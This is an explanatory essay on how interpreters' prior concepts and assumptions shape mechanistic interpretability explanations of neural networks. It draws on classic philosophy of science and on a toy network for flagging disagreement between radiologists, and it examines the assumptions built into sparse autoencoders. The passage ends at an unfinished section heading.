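# Theory-ladenness of interpretability explanations: how an interpreter's concepts limit what can be explained about a neural network

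## Theory-laden observation in science, and what an explanation of a network contains

An observation or explanation is theory-laden when its content, or the case for accepting it, depends on concepts and assumptions that someone held before seeing the evidence. Philosophers of science developed the idea for physics and chemistry, mostly between the 1890s and the 1960s, and many now apply it to scientific evidence in general. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) applied the idea to this field in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that the best explanation of a network depends in part on the interpreter, the person or group who produces the explanation and has to understand it.

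A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the network's errors on data, so no engineer writes down the method the finished network uses to do its task. Researchers have to work out that method afterwards, and the philosophical question is how much their findings depend on the concepts they started with.

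### Duhem, Hanson and Kuhn

In an 1890s essay printed with *The English School and Physical Theories*, the French physicist Pierre Duhem describes a physicist watching a band of light move along a celluloid scale. A mirror on a small iron bar reflects the light. If asked what he is doing, the physicist will not mention the bar; he will say that he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil. Anyone with good eyes can follow the light, but inferring a resistance from its movement requires electrodynamics. Duhem concluded that an experiment in physics consists of an observation and an interpretation, and that physicists report the interpretation to their colleagues. When Henri Victor Regnault studied how gases compress, for example, he and his assistants saw mercury come level with various marks, but his papers record a volume, a pressure and a temperature. Determining the pressure alone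 required the laws of hydrostatics and a disputed law for the compression of mercury.

Duhem concluded that an experiment tests a group of assumptions together. For example, Franz Neumann had proposed that the vibration in polarized light runs parallel to the plane of polarization. Otto Wiener derived from this that certain fringes should appear, set up the experiment, and found none. But his derivation also assumed that the mean kinetic energy of the vibration measures the intensity of light, and Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's proposition could be kept if intensity was measured by potential energy instead. The result was evidence against the whole group of assumptions, and Wiener rejected Neumann's because he trusted the others. Even when everyone agrees that the plate shows no fringes, theory affects which assumptions they accept.

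Norwood Russell Hanson quoted a version of Duhem's laboratory scene and made a stronger claim. In *Patterns of Discovery*, Hanson (1965) imagines Johannes Kepler and Tycho Brahe on a hill at dawn. Kepler thinks the earth moves around a fixed sun, while Tycho thinks the sun moves around a fixed earth. Hanson grants that the same light reaches both men's eyes and that both would sketch a yellow-white disc between a patch of green and a patch of blue. But he holds that Tycho sees the sun begin its daily journey while Kepler sees the horizon dip away from a stationary star, and that neither man first sees a coloured disc and then adds an astronomical opinion. He remarks that Herodotus was at some point halfway through interpreting the Persian wars, whereas nobody is ever halfway through interpreting a line drawing as a box seen from above. He summarizes his view as "Observation of x is shaped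 by prior knowledge of x."

Duhem and Hanson disagree about what a layman observes in a laboratory. Duhem thinks he makes the same observation as the physicist and lacks only the interpretation, while Hanson thinks he must learn some physics before he can see what the physicist sees. Hanson still allows that two people see the same thing to the extent that they share knowledge of it, and Kepler and Tycho share much more than a physicist and a baby do.

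In another of Hanson's cases, which is closer to interpretability, two microbiologists look at the same stained slide. One sees a clot left by bad staining. The other sees a cell organ, the Golgi body, and asks why this technique should produce an artefact here when it reveals genuine organs everywhere else. Looking more closely at the slide will not settle the disagreement, because it is about the staining technique.

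Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), extended the idea from individuals to communities. A scientific community works within a paradigm, a loose collection of theory, experimental practice, chosen problems and approved ways of solving them. Kuhn held that people in rival paradigms can look at the same apparatus and see different things, because what a person sees depends both on what is in front of them and on what past experience has taught them to see. *Disambiguating the Theory-Dependence of Observation thesis (TDOT)* (2011) presents this formulation alongside Hanson's and makes the fair criticism that both are vague.

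### Attention, perception and meaning

The vagueness comes partly from treating several claims as one. *Paradigms in Science* states within a few sentences that expectations influence perception, that earlier theories influence the language of reports, and that presuppositions influence which variables a scientist thinks important. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) separates these claims, which differ greatly in strength.

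One way theory affects observation is by steering what a researcher looks for. Kuhn's example is a stone swinging on a string. An Aristotelian regards the stone as falling under constraint, so he would record its weight, how high it was raised and how long it takes to come to rest. Galileo regarded the swing as constrained circular motion and would record radius, angle and time per swing. This is a thought experiment, since nobody has records of Aristotelian pendulum experiments. The effect is hard to dispute and usually easy to correct, because a researcher who learns that the radius matters can go back and measure it. It does more damage when the assumption is built into the recording equipment. Elisabeth Lloyd described a study of orgasm in female stumptail macaques in which the male's heart rate triggered the recording, although the great majority of the females' orgasms took place in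 sex among females alone. The records therefore left out the usual case, and later readers could not have found it there, whatever their theory.

The claim about perception is that theory shapes what people see or report seeing. Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed subjects trick playing cards, such as a black four of hearts. Subjects reported the normal card and noticed that something was off only after repeated exposures. Arthur Worthington began studying splashing milk drops in 1875 and drew them as symmetrical stars until he turned to photography in 1894 and got irregular splats. When he went back through his old drawings, he found that he had recorded some lopsided splashes and dismissed them as accidents.

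Jerry Fodor attacked this claim in *Observation Reconsidered* (1984). His best-known example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in opposite directions. Someone who has measured the lines and knows they are equal still sees one as longer. Fodor inferred that perception relies on its own fixed set of assumptions and is unaffected by the rest of what a person believes. Two scientists with opposed theories would then have the same perceptions, and could appeal to them in a dispute. Paul Churchland replied in 1988 that if perception relied on fixed assumptions, humans would agree about what they see, but their perception would not be neutral. He added that perception does change with long practice. People wearing lenses that invert the visual field learn to get about, and a trained musician hears structure in a chord that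 a beginner misses. Fodor answered that adapting to lenses does not show that learning a theory changes how anything looks. A scientific education involves plenty of new beliefs and plenty of long training. Fodor seems right that the beliefs do not quickly change perception, and Churchland seems right that the training can slowly change it.

Scientists have found ways around the problem. In the 1920s, Hans Pettersson's assistants reported flashes on a scintillation screen where Ernest Rutherford's did not. James Chadwick visited and, without telling the assistants, alternated normal runs with runs in which no particle could reach the screen. They reported flashes at nearly the same rate either way, and both laboratories could accept that result without giving up any theory.

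According to the claim about meaning, theory determines what an observation report is about. Joseph Priestley taught Antoine Lavoisier to test a gas by running a sample into a graduated tube over water, adding nitric oxide, and reading the change in water level. Priestley took the change as a measure of phlogiston, the substance he believed burning gives off. Lavoisier came to take it as a measure of free oxygen. Both still reported the same water levels, and neither misread or overlooked anything, but they disagreed about what they had measured. Duhem's coil is another example.

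Kuhn probably overstated how far this isolates one paradigm from another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, neuroscientists who disagreed about whether a nerve impulse was an electric current could still agree on the readings and on what "voltage" and "resistance" meant. A theory can also shape an experiment without guaranteeing its result. Robert Millikan designed his oil-drop experiment, and described its results, on the assumption that electric charge comes in equal units, but the measurements could still have shown that it does not. Several recent philosophers go further and question whether theory-ladenness is a problem at all, since the assumptions behind a thermometer reading, if true, are what make the reading useful.

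In 1988, James Bogen and James Woodward gave a different kind of answer by separating data from phenomena. Data are the individual records. When Bernard Katz measured electrical activity in nerve fibres, his numbers reflected the galvanometer, the placing of the electrodes, the deterioration of the nerve, and the footsteps of his teacher A. V. Hill on the stairs outside. Theories of the nerve don't predict such numbers and don't need to. Phenomena are the stable regularities that researchers infer from data and use to test theories, such as the melting of lead at about 327.5 °C. On this account, how a dial looked to one observer matters much less than the step from data to phenomenon, where someone decides which records to trust, which disturbances to subtract and what pattern the remainder shows. These decisions require background assumptions, though rival theorists often agree on them.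 *Theory and Observation in the Philosophy of Science* defends the old distinction between theory and observation in a similar spirit, arguing that the arguments against it show at most that nobody can draw it by treating observation as free of theory.

### Activations, features, circuits and interventions

Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that writing out a language model in full as a single enormous function would not explain what it does in a particular context. A mechanistic explanation has to pick out parts, describe what each part does, and show how they produce the behaviour together. Interpretability researchers have a small vocabulary for this, which can be introduced with a toy network.

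Suppose two radiologists read the same scan, and each votes 1 for a tumour or 0 for none. The network receives the votes *x*₁ and *x*₂ and should output 1 when they disagree, so that a third radiologist can take a look. It has two internal units, *a* and *b*, and an output *y*:

*a* = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

*b* = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)

*y* = *a* + *b*

| First vote | Second vote | *a* | *b* | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
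| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. For the second row, it is (1, 0). In a large language model, each layer's list contains thousands of numbers.

A feature is a variable that, according to the interpreter, the network represents and uses. For unit *a*, an obvious candidate is "the first radiologist alone reports a tumour". In large networks, single units rarely have such a simple interpretation, so researchers often look instead for directions in activation space, where each activation is a point. A popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list.

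An intervention means setting an internal value by hand and observing what changes downstream. In the second row, forcing *a* to 0 drops the output from 1 to 0. Interventions matter because a unit can correlate with a property without affecting the output. Suppose the toy network had a third unit that copied the first vote and had a weight of zero on the output. A probe, a separate classifier trained to read a property off the activations, would recover the first vote perfectly from that unit, yet setting the unit to any value would change nothing downstream. Millière and Buckner compare probing to reading a word off the ripples made by throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough decoder might succeed, but that would not show that the pond represents the word.

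Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this into a test, which they adapt from Jacqueline Harding's work of 2023. A pattern of activation *h*(*x*) represents a property *Z* if it meets these conditions:

- Information: *h*(*x*) has high enough mutual information with *Z* for a probe to succeed.
- Use: removing that information by an intervention makes the network worse at its task.
- Misrepresentation: an intervention can insert the information where it does not belong, and the network then tends to treat the input as having *Z*.

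Unit *a* passes. It is 1 exactly when only the first radiologist reports a tumour, and forcing it to 0 makes the network miss that disagreement. In the first row, where both radiologists vote 0, setting *a* to 1 makes the network wrongly flag a disagreement.

A circuit is the part of a network that an interpreter believes produces some behaviour, together with an account of what its components do. In the toy case, the circuit is the whole network. One unit detects the first radiologist voting alone, the other detects the second voting alone, and the output adds them. Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, observed that a physicist always has two sorts of apparatus in mind, the glass and metal one he handles and the schematic one he reasons about. An interpreter likewise has both the arrays of weights and the diagram with labelled boxes.

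Researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside a network and for a property of the world. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher, collects examples. In their 2020 paper on circuits, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that "Features are connected by weights", which puts features inside the network, but they also described neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which belong to dogs. Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle, which does the representing (such as the value of *a*), from the content, which is what it represents (such as the fact that the first radiologist alone reported a tumour). The simplest approach is to use "feature" for the variable inside the network and "property" for the thing outside it. A researcher can read off a unit's value exactly, but to give its content they need words they already had, such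 as those for radiologists and tumours.

### Where theory enters when every number is exact

Neural networks are unusual objects of scientific study. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that an interpreter knows all the weights and can compute the output for any input, repeat any experiment perfectly, and intervene anywhere to arbitrary precision. The coloured patches in a functional brain scan, by contrast, depend on assumptions that link radio signals to blood oxygen and blood oxygen to the firing of neurons. Reading an activation requires no such assumptions, because the activation is itself a quantity the network computes with. This reading has no counterpart to Regnault's mercury, Katz's galvanometer, or Hill on the stairs.

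Theory enters mainly when researchers choose which numbers to look at and decide what those numbers represent. It does not enter through faulty or disputed instruments, and perception has little influence when a computer prints a list of numbers. Perception matters more when researchers look at plots or at sets of inputs that strongly activate a unit, and there they can repeat Worthington's mistake. Researchers must posit most features and then look for them, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi liken features to subatomic particles.

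Even the toy network illustrates this. Instead of *a* and *b*, an interpreter can describe the same two numbers by their sum, *s* = *a* + *b*, and their difference, *d* = *a* − *b*. When the radiologists disagree, *s* is 1 and *d* is either 1 or −1, depending on which of them reported the tumour. No information is lost, since *a* and *b* can be recovered from *s* and *d*. The network seems to use information about who reported the tumour when it is described by *a* and *b*, because each unit concerns one particular radiologist and changing either unit alone changes the output. When it is described by *s* and *d*, it does not, because changing *d* while holding *s* fixed leaves the output unchanged.

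The two interpreters have the same weights and the same table, and they would agree on the result of every intervention. One might defend *a* and *b* because the network applies its cut-off at zero to each separately, while the other might defend *s* and *d* because the output depends on *s* alone. Each is relying on a view of what makes a variable part of a computation, which they did not get from the numbers.

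## The claim and the argument for it

The two interpreters of the toy network disagreed because of views they held before they saw any numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think every explanation in interpretability depends on its interpreter in a similar way. They hold that the best explanation of a network is relative to the interpreter's initial concepts, their priors (how likely they consider various hypotheses beforehand), and the kinds of explanation they find easy to understand.

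The claim is about which explanation is best, and two people can differ on that while agreeing on all the facts. Suppose a network multiplies two numbers by adding their logarithms. That description is an excellent explanation for someone who knows what a logarithm is. Someone who doesn't can accept that it is true, but will get more from a table of worked examples, at least until they learn the concept.

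### The premises

Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't number the steps of their argument, but it comes to this:

1. A good explanation of a network is accurate, much shorter than a full record of what the network does, and understandable to its interpreter.
2. How short an explanation can be, and whether an interpreter understands it, depend on the concepts and priors the interpreter already has.
3. No method can find structure in a network without prior assumptions about what that structure is like.
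4. So every good explanation of a network depends on theory that someone held beforehand.

Premise 1 comes from a view of understanding as compression. Someone who has the equation for a pendulum and its starting position can reproduce any number of recorded positions, so they no longer need the record. But a zip file compresses a document without explaining it, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi count a compression as an explanation only if it helps someone understand.

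Premise 2 is about the audience. Write *B* for everything an interpreter already knows and can use, and *L*(*E* | *B*) for the length of an explanation *E* when its reader has *B*. If a second reader knows the same things except for one concept *C*, then roughly

*L*(*E* | *B* without *C*) ≤ *L*(*E* | *B*) + *L*(*C* | *B* without *C*).

The second reader needs at most the original explanation plus a lesson on the missing concept, and they need the lesson only once. After learning logarithms, for example, they can read every later explanation that uses them at its shorter length. The dependence in premise 2 is therefore real, but it may be temporary if the reader can learn the missing concept.

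Ayonrinde and Jaburi support premise 3, which is about the method, with the example of the sparse autoencoder. Anyone who uses one assumes that each feature is a direction in activation space and that only a few features are active on any one input, even though the tool can seem to find features from the activations alone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also cite a proof by Francesco Locatello and colleagues that a related kind of learning is impossible in general without assumptions about the data. Choosing another tool replaces the assumptions with different ones. In AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), a podcast interview, Sharkey describes a method that splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. It relies on the assumptions that the weights are a sum of separate mechanisms, that the network uses as few of them as possible on any one input, and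 that each is simple.

Either premise could be true without the other. Suppose an engineer writes a network's weights by hand so that it runs a known program. Premise 3 doesn't apply, because nobody has to search for the structure, but a reader who has never learned about logarithms still can't follow an explanation that uses them. Now suppose that all interpreters have the same concepts and find the same things easy. Explanations would no longer differ by audience, but interpreters would still need assumptions to search an ordinary trained network.

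The conclusion applies only to good explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe what they call the straightforward explanation, a step-by-step record of the arithmetic by which a network turns one input into one output. This record exists for every network and every input, and it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output. It requires no assumptions about features or mechanisms, but it is useless to nearly everyone because it is enormously long and covers only one input. The argument excludes this almost theory-free explanation only through premise 1.

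### Andrews and the theory-free ideal

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "theory-free ideal" for the hope of removing all human assumptions from an explanation. They take the term from *The Devil in the Data*, by the philosopher of science Andrews (2023). A later version, *The Immortal Science of ML* (2025), argues at length against the idea that scientists who use machine learning can get discoveries from data alone. A Royal Society and Alan Turing Institute report, for example, described the standard approach as searching a large data set for hidden patterns without considering where the data came from or what anyone already knows about the system.

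Andrews uses "theory" broadly, for any knowledge or conceptualization of the thing under study. It is sensible for researchers to restrict theory to its proper role so that they do not assume what they set out to test. Under the ideal, researchers would go further and minimize or eliminate theory. Andrews objects that this is impossible, and that trying to do it is harmful because researchers keep their assumptions without examining them.

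The argument for impossibility starts from induction, the step from observed cases to unobserved ones. A person needs a concept of a thing even to count several experiences as instances of it. Machine learning is a formal method of induction, so it needs conceptual resources too. Andrews also draws on David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that no learning algorithm does better than any other across all possible learning environments if every environment is equally likely.

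Suppose, for example, that a learner has seen three of the four rows in the table of the radiologists' votes. The output is 0 when neither radiologist votes for a tumour and 1 when exactly one does. The learner has to predict the output when both do. Of the 16 ways to assign 0 or 1 to the four combinations of votes, two fit the known rows. One gives 0 in the last row, so it detects disagreement. The other gives 1, so it detects any report of a tumour. If both are equally likely, every rule for guessing is right half the time. To do better, the learner has to assume something that isn't in the three rows.

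Andrews acknowledges that it takes "some artistic license" to read the theorems as a result about induction in general. Even on that reading, they are not enough to establish the claim about interpreters. They show that a learner must assume something, but that assumption might be only a preference for simple rules, which everybody might share. If all interpreters made the same assumptions, their explanations would depend on theory without being relative to the interpreter. Explanations are relative to the interpreter because interpreters make different assumptions, as users of sparse autoencoders and users of Sharkey's method do.

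Andrews uses two cases to argue that the harm is real. The successful case is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shape a protein folds into. Its designers used biology throughout. They supplied it with alignments of related proteins, because positions that change together over evolution are likely to touch in the folded molecule. During training, they penalized shapes that violate the geometry of the bonds between amino acids. They then judged the results against structures that other scientists had obtained by experiment.

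The method that failed is a popular way of plotting gene activity in single cells. Researchers measure thousands of genes, reduce the measurements to tens of dimensions and then to two, and look for groups of cells in the resulting picture. Its supporters recommend it as data-driven and free of human bias. In 2021, Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it on an artificial shape they already knew. They could not recover the shape from the picture, which also contained groupings absent from the original.

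These cases illustrate the harm, but they are weaker evidence of its cause. AlphaFold was trained on and tested against known protein structures, whereas the researchers plotting cells were exploring data with no known answer. That difference could account for much of the gap in success, however openly each group stated its assumptions. Chari and Pachter's test is useful either way, and an interpreter can do the same by testing a method on a network whose workings are already known.

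### Four stages of one study

According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, theory enters an interpretability study at four stages: problem formulation, model design, model selection and semantic interpretation. They mainly illustrate model design, so an invented example may help with the other stages. Suppose a hospital has a large network that predicts tumours from chest scans. A team wants to know which properties of a scan the network uses, so it decides to train a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations. The "model" in model design and model selection is this autoencoder, not the hospital's network.

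When formulating the problem, the team decides which behaviour to explain, which layer to examine and which scans to run through the network. If it uses only scans of adults, the autoencoder has no examples from which to learn a direction for something that appears only in children. This omission resembles the one in Lloyd's macaque example. Andrews lists data collection as a separate stage, which seems wise.

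In designing the autoencoder, the team commits itself to sparse features that are directions, and it must also choose a type of autoencoder. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest entries for each input and sets the rest to zero, while JumpReLU sets to zero any entry below a learned threshold. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that both rely on a conjecture, the Monotonic Importance Heuristic, that a feature's value is rarely both small and important. If a faint shadow matters to the network even when its feature has a small value, either type may discard it.

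Next the team trains several autoencoders and selects one. An autoencoder with 20,000 directions might reproduce the activations more accurately than one with 2,000, but split what the doctors regard as one kind of shadow into a dozen. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say researchers make such commitments either because they expect them to fit the data or because they expect them to make the results easier for people to understand. If the team keeps the shorter list because its doctors can read it, that choice reflects what the doctors understand and is not yet evidence that the network works with 2,000 features.

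Finally the team has to say what each direction represents. It collects the scans that activate direction 412 most strongly, and a doctor sees that nearly all of them show advanced tumours. A technician looks at the same scans and sees a small metal letter in the corner, which only one clinic places there. That clinic takes the most serious cases. The doctor and the technician could agree on every statistic, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi say researchers with different theories often can.

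The disagreement over direction 412 is easy to settle. The team can find scans with the letter and no tumour, or paint the letter out, and see how the activation along the direction changes. But somebody has to think of the letter first, and the doctor might never have thought of it. The assumption that features are directions is harder to test, because a sparse autoencoder returns a list of directions for any activations. A poor fit shows up only as an error in reproducing the activations, which too short a list or too little training can also cause.

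### Value-ladenness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the best explanation also depends on what the interpreter wants to do with it. Someone who wants to guarantee that a network is safe needs more detail than someone who wants to nudge its behaviour in roughly the right direction. They call this value-ladenness, and compare interpretability with climate science and public health, where the amount of evidence people demand depends partly on how a result will be used.

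Dmitry Vaintrob made a related point in a 2025 post, *Dmitry's Koan*. He maintains that nobody can interpret a neural network as such, but only "at a given scale of precision", and admits that this is "true but a bit banal". At one extreme, consider a crude program that predicts the next word from counts of short word sequences, up to three or four words long. Measure prediction error by the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Then the share of a large language model's improvement that the crude program accounts for is

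(*L*₀ − *L*ₙ) / (*L*₀ − *L*ₘ),

where *L*₀ is the loss of an untrained network, *L*ₙ that of the crude program, and *L*ₘ that of the model. Vaintrob says that for Llama, Meta's family of language models, this share is almost all of it. Nobody would conclude that word counts explain Llama, because most of what makes a model good lies in the last small part of the loss. At the other extreme, an exact account would have to include every accident of training. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add, crediting Nora Belrose, that an interpreter must also choose a measure of precision. An account of the scan network might predict its yes-or-no verdict correctly 99 times in 100 and still be badly wrong about the probabilities behind the verdicts.

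They treat Vaintrob's point as a direct consequence of value-ladenness, which seems only partly right, because much of his post is about the network. He describes a circuit that stores a quotation from obscure fan fiction which circulated online a few dozen times. The circuit slightly improves the model's predictions, even on new text, but it is far less general than a circuit for concepts related to Paris. How general a circuit is does not depend on anyone's purposes, but an interpreter's purposes do affect how many of the less general circuits they decide to include.

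Value-ladenness can easily occur without a difference in theory. Two members of the scan team may share every concept and assumption but want different explanations, because one has to certify the network and the other has to write a leaflet for patients. The toy network is the reverse case. The interpreter who prefers *a* and *b* and the one who prefers *s* and *d* both want an exact account of the same four rows, for the same purpose, but disagree about which variables belong in it.

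*The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) criticizes the inference that a predictive model must be free of values because it follows no explicit theory of its subject. Someone still chose what the model should predict and which data to train it on.

### Underdetermination, anthropomorphism and relativism

Evidence underdetermines an explanation when it fits more than one. The learner with three rows of the table had this problem. They understood both candidate rules and needed only the fourth row to decide between them. A reader may also lack the concepts to understand an explanation even when the evidence settles it, as when the engineer who wrote a network's weights by hand can show that exactly one program fits. In practice, the two problems often occur together. Interpreters bring assumptions to a trained network largely because its activations alone fit many different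 lists of features.

Anthropomorphism is describing a network as though it were a person. Saying that the scan network "worries about" a shadow applies everyday psychology to it, and everyday psychology is a theory of a sort, so anthropomorphic explanations are always theory-laden. But most theory-laden explanations attribute no human traits to the network, such as those that assume its features are sparse. Avoiding psychological words therefore does not solve the problem that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe, because an interpreter who avoids them can still depend on theory.

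Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that each network has a single ideal explanation in terms of its own learned structure, which they call the ur-explanation, and that other explanations match it more or less closely no matter who reads them. They therefore reject relativism about explanations, the view that an explanation can be true for one interpreter and false for another. On their view, a doctor finding the label "advanced tumours" natural does not make direction 412 represent advanced tumours. Interpreters differ in which of the reasonably accurate explanations they can understand and use.

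Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, go further and doubt that a network has one correct division into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells, and none of these is the level at which life really works. They argue that interpreters should likewise choose a division according to whether they want to control outputs, understand generalization or detect deception. This pluralism is based on goals, so one interpreter with one set of concepts can use several divisions in turn. It is not relativism, because whether a particular division lets someone predict the result of an intervention is a matter of fact, the same for every interpreter.

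### Two objections

The claim that interpretability is theory-laden may seem trivial if all science is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi invite this objection by citing Kuhn, Duhem and Karl Popper for the statement that all observations are theory-laden. That statement adds little to their case, because much of the support for it came from observations made by eye or with instruments, whereas by their own account an interpreter can read an activation exactly.

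*Machine Learning and Theory Ladenness* (2024) suggests a better use for the idea, which is to take for granted that models involve theory and ask how, and what role the theory plays. It also describes experiments in which theory has a strong role, leading scientists to expect a particular observation. Theory has a different role in sparse autoencoders, whose users assume that a feature will be a rarely active direction but don't predict which features they will find. The scan team could be astonished by direction 412 without ever questioning that features are directions. A researcher can check which results depend on such an assumption by dropping it and repeating the work. The complaint is fair when someone says only that everything is theory-laden, but it has little force against a list of particular assumptions and their effects.

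The other objection is that the argument rests on a confusion between discovering an explanation and communicating it. A chemist who knows why iron rusts will explain the same discovery differently to a colleague and to a child. If premise 2 is only about how to present results to different people, it gives no reason to think the results depend on the interpreter. Somebody might find a network's structure with an automated search that uses no human concepts, and then look for the best way to describe it.

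Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept the distinction elsewhere in their paper. When they discuss their conjecture that humans can understand what matters in a network, they say that finding an explanation may take a great deal of computation, but that people should be able to understand it once it has been found by whatever means. Yet when they argue that explanations are theory-laden, they use "theory-laden" to cover both the assumptions of the method and the background of the audience. These problems need different remedies, because a researcher corrects a false assumption about sparsity by changing the method and makes up for an unfamiliar concept by teaching it.

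Still, researchers cannot fully separate the two activities at present. A team usually has to understand part of a network before it knows which experiment to run next. The technician's remark about the metal letter was communication, but it also made the decisive test possible. Researchers also design their tools around readers' needs when they prefer sparse features because people find them easier to label. So the objection shows that the argument supports two claims, one about searching and one about understanding, and that evidence for either may not settle the other. It does not show that the claim about understanding is only a matter of presentation.

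### Model theory and domain theory

In an appendix, Ayonrinde and Jaburi divide the theory an interpreter might need into two sorts. Model theory covers how neural networks generalize, how they represent things, and what structure to expect in their activations. Domain theory covers whatever the network was trained on, such as the biology of proteins for a network that predicts their properties.

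They hold that all interpretability requires model theory, but that an interpreter can start work on a protein network knowing little about proteins. They hope biologists will learn new things about proteins by studying what the network has learned.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on Andrews, but they say that an interpreter needs little domain theory. Andrews's examples mostly concern such theory, like the biology that went into AlphaFold. The two positions are compatible because the interpreter studies the network, so knowledge of networks is the interpreter's domain knowledge, and Andrews's argument applies to it.

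The division also weakens the claim considerably. Interpreters of protein networks, scan networks and language models can share a model theory, test it on networks whose workings they know, and correct it, so the theory is less personal than the phrase "the interpreter's initial set of concepts" suggests. And if people can learn new biology from a network, the concepts they start with do not fix the limit of what they can eventually explain.

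Ayonrinde and Jaburi may underestimate how much domain theory an interpreter needs, because their last stage, semantic interpretation, depends on it. A team who know no biology could show that a protein network uses a certain direction, and predict how the network's output will change when they alter that direction. But they couldn't report that the direction represents the place where a drug attaches to the protein unless one of them knew that proteins have such places.

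## Explanations by features: what the method assumes and what it finds

In the scan example, the team could not test whether direction 412 tracks a metal letter until the technician thought of the letter. Some methods for finding features always depend on such suggestions, because the researcher supplies a list of concepts and then checks which ones match something in the network.

### Starting from a list of concepts

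A probe tests one concept at a time, because someone has to label the inputs that fit the concept before training the probe. In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues added a way to check whether the network uses the concept. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an image classifier recognises zebras by their stripes. The researcher collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in the network. The direction perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary represents stripes, and Kim and colleagues call it a concept activation vector. The researcher then checks, for many zebra pictures, whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra".

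Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues published in 2017, starts with a network's units and tests which concept best matches each one. It relies on a large set of images in which people had outlined and labelled things such as objects, parts and materials. For each unit, the researchers mark the image regions where it is most active and measure how well those regions overlap the outlines for each label. They give the unit the label with the best overlap, if that overlap is large enough. If a unit responds to something nobody outlined, it gets a misleading label or none.

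Bau and colleagues also rotated the axes of a layer, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of old ones. Fewer of the new units matched a label, although the rotation lost no information. The list of human concepts was the same both times, so the difference must come from the network. The list limits which concepts researchers can find with this method, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find any of them.

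Anyone can read such a list and see what is missing from it, which is an advantage. But these methods cannot return a concept that nobody supplied, so a researcher who hopes to discover new concepts needs a method that works from unlabeled activations alone.

### Why activations alone cannot settle the features

In 2019, Locatello and colleagues proved an impossibility result that limits what such a method can do. If several independent variables generate some data, then infinitely many other sets of variables have the same joint distribution as the original ones, even though each variable in those sets is a mixture of all the originals. Any of these sets could have generated the data, so nobody can tell from the data alone which one did.

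Two variables are enough to show how this works. Let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be independent, each with the standard Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

*u* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂) / √2

*v* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂) / √2

The joint density of *z*₁ and *z*₂ depends only on *z*₁² + *z*₂², which equals *u*² + *v*². So *u* and *v* are also independent standard Gaussians. The data form a round cloud whichever pair of axes we use, so they give no reason to prefer one pair.

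A preference for sparsity can decide between the original and rotated axes if the data do not form a round cloud. Suppose that usually only one of the two variables is non-zero, so that a typical point is (2, 0). On the rotated axes this point becomes (1.41, 1.41). The sum of squares is 4 either way, but the sum of absolute values rises from 2 to 2.83. A researcher who prefers the smaller sum will choose the original axes.

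In the toy network, the same sparsity rule favours *a* and *b* over *s* and *d*. When the radiologists disagree, *a* and *b* are (1, 0) or (0, 1), with a sum of 1. If *s* and *d* are rescaled so that the change of axes is a pure rotation, they are (0.71, 0.71) or (0.71, −0.71), and their absolute values sum to 1.41. But the interpreter who preferred *s* and *d* did so because the output depends on *s* alone, and a smaller sum does not address that reason. If a network's real variables usually took values like (1.41, 1.41) and (1.41, −1.41), the rule would favour the wrong axes. For the round cloud, it favours no axes, because the average sum is the same on every pair.

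### The assumptions in a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders turn this preference into a training objective. Let *h* be an activation. The autoencoder first computes a longer list of numbers *z*, most of them zero, and then uses *z* to compute an approximation *ĥ* of the original activation:

*z* = max(0, *Wh* + *c*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *b*

Training adjusts the matrices *W* and *D* and the constants *b* and *c* to reduce

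‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ |*z*ᵢ|.

Researchers call each entry of *z*, together with its direction in *D*, a latent. The word is useful because it leaves open whether the network itself uses that variable. The full set of directions is the dictionary.

The formula for *ĥ* assumes that features are directions, since it adds up fixed directions in varying amounts. A feature whose direction depended on which other features were present would not fit. No entry of *z* can be negative, so a latent can only be absent or present to some degree, and an opposite such as "not formal" needs its own latent. The formula for *z* also assumes that a weighted sum and a cut-off are enough to detect each feature.

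The first term in the objective, the squared error, counts an error of a given size equally in every direction, whether or not the rest of the network responds to that direction. The second term, the sum of absolute values from the rotation example, reflects the assumption that few features are present at once. Researchers choose λ to set how much accuracy they will give up for sparsity. They also fix the length of each direction in *D* at 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the entries of *z* smaller and the directions longer. They choose the number of latents in advance, although nobody knows how many features the network has.

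Each of these choices is reasonable as a first attempt, and several have alternatives. For instance, TopK needs no second term because it directly limits the number of non-zero entries.

### Which concepts each design can recover

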